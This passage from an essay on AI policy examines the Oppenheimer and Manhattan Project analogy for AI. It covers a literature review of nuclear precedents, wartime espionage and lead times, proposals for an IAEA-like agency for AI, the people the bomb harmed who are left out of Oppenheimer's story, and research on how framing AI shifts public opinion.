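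AI's ability to act on its own makes the stakes higher than the nuclear comparison suggests. Leaders who fear retaliation can deter one another from using nuclear weapons, but threatening another country does not help if neither country controls the AI system. *Superintelligence Strategy* accordingly lists uncontrolled AI as a separate threat, alongside rival states and terrorists. The people who choose to build and release such systems are still responsible for the results, much as the owner of a dangerous animal is responsible for what it does.

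### What Hatz's review defends

Hatz searched the web and several databases of research papers for English-language publications that combined AI with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She also followed up references. The 43 works in her review are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case in enough depth and works that made no recommendations.

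She sorted the works by the problem they address:

- how societies first deal with a technology that may transform them
- security and rivalry between states
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within one country, where researchers look at nuclear power plants as well as aviation and medicines

Hatz found three uses of nuclear history that do not require AI to be much like a bomb. First, it provides concepts, including some that clarify how the two differ. For instance, researchers who took the idea of an arms race seriously mostly concluded that competition in AI as a whole is not one, because AI is not a specific weapon. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. Third, it widens the range of policies that people will discuss, so some researchers have revived the 1946 idea of international control.

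Her method somewhat favours this conclusion, since a researcher who thought nuclear history had nothing to offer would be unlikely to write the kind of work she was looking for. But her main point, that a policy can be worth studying even if it failed or would not work for AI, does not depend on how many works she found.

The review covers proposals for governing AI, but most people who compare themselves to Oppenheimer aren't making such proposals, so Hatz's defence applies to them only in part. It applies well to warnings: a researcher who joined a company because a rival seemed dangerous can learn from the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after the German threat had faded, whether or not AI is like a bomb. It also applies to some concepts, such as "technically sweet", which describes a temptation that Hinton could recognise in his own work on neural networks.

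The analogy is harder to defend as a way to widen people's imagination. If a researcher revives a bold plan from 1946, others can judge it on its merits, regardless of its origin. But an executive who claims to be in Oppenheimer's position is claiming only a likeness, so differences in ownership and purpose count directly against the claim. Such a grand comparison may also do more to make the speaker seem important than to help anyone understand the situation.

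### Espionage and the value of a lead

A warning from nuclear history can apply to AI despite the differences, as in Ord's argument about secrecy. He was responding to a suggestion that developers make AI more powerful first and work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. This plan depends on having a lead over competitors, because a developer without one would fall behind if it stopped for safety work.

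Ord cites the scale of wartime spying as evidence against it. Soviet intelligence obtained perhaps 10,000 typed pages about the bomb. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD committee's report in September 1941, around the time American scientists learned of its findings. Attempts at secrecy could also reveal information. In August 1945 the US government published an official history of the project, the Smyth Report, and then removed a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

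Ord estimates from this record that key ideas would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough, so he wants safety research to start early. He considers the objection that Soviet spies had an unusual advantage because many educated Westerners sympathised with communism. He replies that a belief in open technology might motivate people to leak secrets today.

Ord's advice is sound, but the history supports it less directly than he suggests. The Soviet Union knew a great deal about the bomb by 1945 but needed four more years to test one because it lacked enough uranium and the plants to process it. Ord cites estimates that spying saved it only one or two years. Four years would be a long time to work on AI safety, but an AI company's lead is likely to be shorter because its main rivals already have chips and a thief can copy weights as well as ideas. The case for starting safety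 work early depends more on those two facts than on Cairncross's spying.

Secrecy can also make a race worse. Windows on Theory argues that secrecy probably accelerated the arms race after the war, when people who wanted more American weapons could point to exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength.

### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023, Altman recommended the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent, and António Guterres later proposed a similar body for AI. Supporters in Hatz's review want such an agency to set safety standards, carry out research and check that countries comply. Critics mostly raise the familiar objections about software, speed and private ownership.

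The original International Atomic Energy Agency has also had trouble enforcing its rules. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Most proposals for an AI equivalent of the IAEA understate how political the agency's origins were. President Eisenhower suggested it in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology and limit the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich, he also wanted to make nuclear technology seem legitimate despite its risks and to turn public attention away from bombs. An AI company that calls for inspections may have a similar interest, because approval from an international agency would reassure its customers. Röhrlich also notes that countries adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the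 most reliable ones available.

They agreed partly because the agency offered help with nuclear energy as well as inspections. One proposal that Hatz reviews, "Chips for Peace", would copy this bargain. Member countries would regulate the most capable AI, share its benefits and restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out. The offer is attractive only if members get something they could not get otherwise, and Chinese companies already give capable models away.

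Another study in the review argues that governments could verify an AI agreement about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if inspectors focused on chips and did not try to judge software. That is plausible for training, which takes many chips in one or a few places. Inspecting chips would do much less to control a model that someone had already copied. The IAEA can follow nuclear material from enrichment to waste storage, but an AI agency might lose track of a model as soon as its developer finished it.

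Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with AI than what they possess. They cite the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for how American and Soviet warships should behave near one another but did not limit how many each country could have. Governments could reach such agreements sooner than they could build an agency, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI governance has to operate at "software speed". But rules about behaviour do nothing to prevent accidents with a system that nobody fully controls.

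### The people missing from Oppenheimer's story

Around 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, according to Ord, and Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of its cost. The uranium plants and other facilities at Oak Ridge accounted for 60%. A typical member of the project would probably be a construction worker in Tennessee.

The physicists became famous partly because of publicity. In *Why the fascination with Oppenheimer?* (Physics Today, 2023), the historian of science Ryan Dahn observes that the Smyth Report described their work in detail but played down the contributions of chemists, engineers and metallurgists. He adds that people rarely remember who designed a weapon, and that nobody blames the inventors of the firebomb for Dresden. He thinks Oppenheimer still fascinates people largely because they assume scientists are morally better than others and are disturbed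 that scientists made the bomb. Dahn warns against making too much of the scientists' eloquent doubts, which did not change the course of the war.

The belief in exceptional scientists is also common in AI. Vice's *The People Building AI with Existential Risk Are Really Not Getting Oppenheimer* reported that Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, had hoped Nolan's film would be a true-story "Avengers of Science". AI also depends on people who label data and build data centres, but discussions of an Oppenheimer moment seldom mention them.

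The bomb's victims are almost absent from the film *Oppenheimer*. When Oppenheimer imagines the bomb's effects, he sees the skin peeling from the face of a young white woman. In The Conversation's *Oppenheimer is a disappointment and a lost opportunity*, the historian Naoko Wake writes that about one in ten survivors of the bombings was Korean, and that 3,000 to 4,000 of those affected were Americans of Japanese ancestry, many of them children visiting relatives.

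The first people the bomb harmed lived in New Mexico. Tens of thousands lived within 50 miles of the Trinity test, and the authorities neither warned nor evacuated them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Oppenheimer Remains Largely Faithful to History, But Some Critical Pieces are Missing*. Children played in the fallout as if it were snow. *So You’ve Seen Oppenheimer* reports that Groves said he didn't warn residents because of secrecy. When the film opened, American University's *What Does 'Oppenheimer' Get Wrong?* (2023) pointed out that the federal law compensating people exposed to other nuclear tests did not cover these New Mexicans. Congress included them in 2025. Before the test, the army had evicted families to make room for the laboratory, and miners in Canada and the Belgian Congo had dug the uranium.

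These omissions matter most to the claim that the makers are responsible. A story about Oppenheimer's conscience makes responsibility look like a feeling, judged by whether he suffers enough. The people downwind needed a warning, and later medical care and compensation. Likewise, Hinton's regret and Altman's unease do little for someone who loses a job or a relative because of AI, unless those feelings change what companies do.

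The Oppenheimer analogy also makes it easy to treat building the technology as settled. Viewers of the film know from the start that the bomb will work, so the drama is about how he will live with it. An opinion article in Common Dreams calls it "politically reckless" to use the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, and advocates a worldwide effort to demilitarise technology instead.

Cruvinel Santiago and Rand (2024), in *Beyond the cinematic feat*, complain instead that Nolan gives scientists too little responsibility. In one scene Oppenheimer tries to advise an officer on how high the bomb should explode, and the officer replies that the army will take it from there. The two physicists fear that audiences will excuse scientists who helped to use the bomb as well as build it. Their criticism fits the record, because the real Oppenheimer gave officers careful instructions about the height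 of the explosion. Dahn holds Truman's administration and the air force responsible for dropping the bomb. He is right about who gave the orders, but Oppenheimer helped to carry them out.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a biography has to focus on its subject. The anthropologist Ryo Morimoto told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that he had not expected to see the Japanese side in a film about Oppenheimer, who had little connection to Japan. The comparison can also encourage people to object. *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an opinion article in Scientific American, draws on his warnings about an arms race, which the United States ignored, to call for cooperation with rivals over AI. Another writer in the magazine, an AI scientist, uses the Manhattan Project to express the worry that colleagues are too detached from the effects of their work.

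This is a good defence of citing Oppenheimer on what governments should do once a dangerous technology exists. He has less to offer someone who is still deciding whether to build it, because he never seriously considered stopping. Rotblat did, and his story would be more useful to an AI researcher in that position. But it is much less famous, which is a drawback for anyone trying to reach the public.

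### Whether the comparison changes anyone's mind

Critics and defenders of the Oppenheimer analogy both assume that comparisons affect what people think. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors for AI, argues that they influence policy and the law. But there appears to be no published experiment on whether comparing AI to the atomic bomb changes public opinion, so the claim that the analogy frightens people, or prepares them to accept a race, is a guess.

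Some experiments have tested other descriptions of AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read a description of AI as social progress supported it more than people who read a description of it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference on their own. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 American adults, some of whom read a short message about AI before answering questions. The messages concerned bias, and the institute considered metaphors including an amplifier, a telescope and a rigged game, but not a bomb.

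GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. They concluded that anyone who wants to convey the dangers of such a race has to explain the policy trade-offs, which speakers who mention Oppenheimer seldom do.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people, also gives some reason to doubt that the comparison persuades people by raising the stakes. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Nobody has tested Oppenheimer's story in this way, and it might do better than an abstract warning because it is about a person.

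*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people about AI, gave them a packet of articles to read and surveyed them again to see whether describing AI in human terms changed their views. The same method could easily test the effect of comparing AI to the bomb, using two packets that differ only in whether they make the comparison. The questions should cover support for a national AI project as well as for regulation, because Karp and Schallenberg used the comparison to argue for opposite policies and it might increase support for both.
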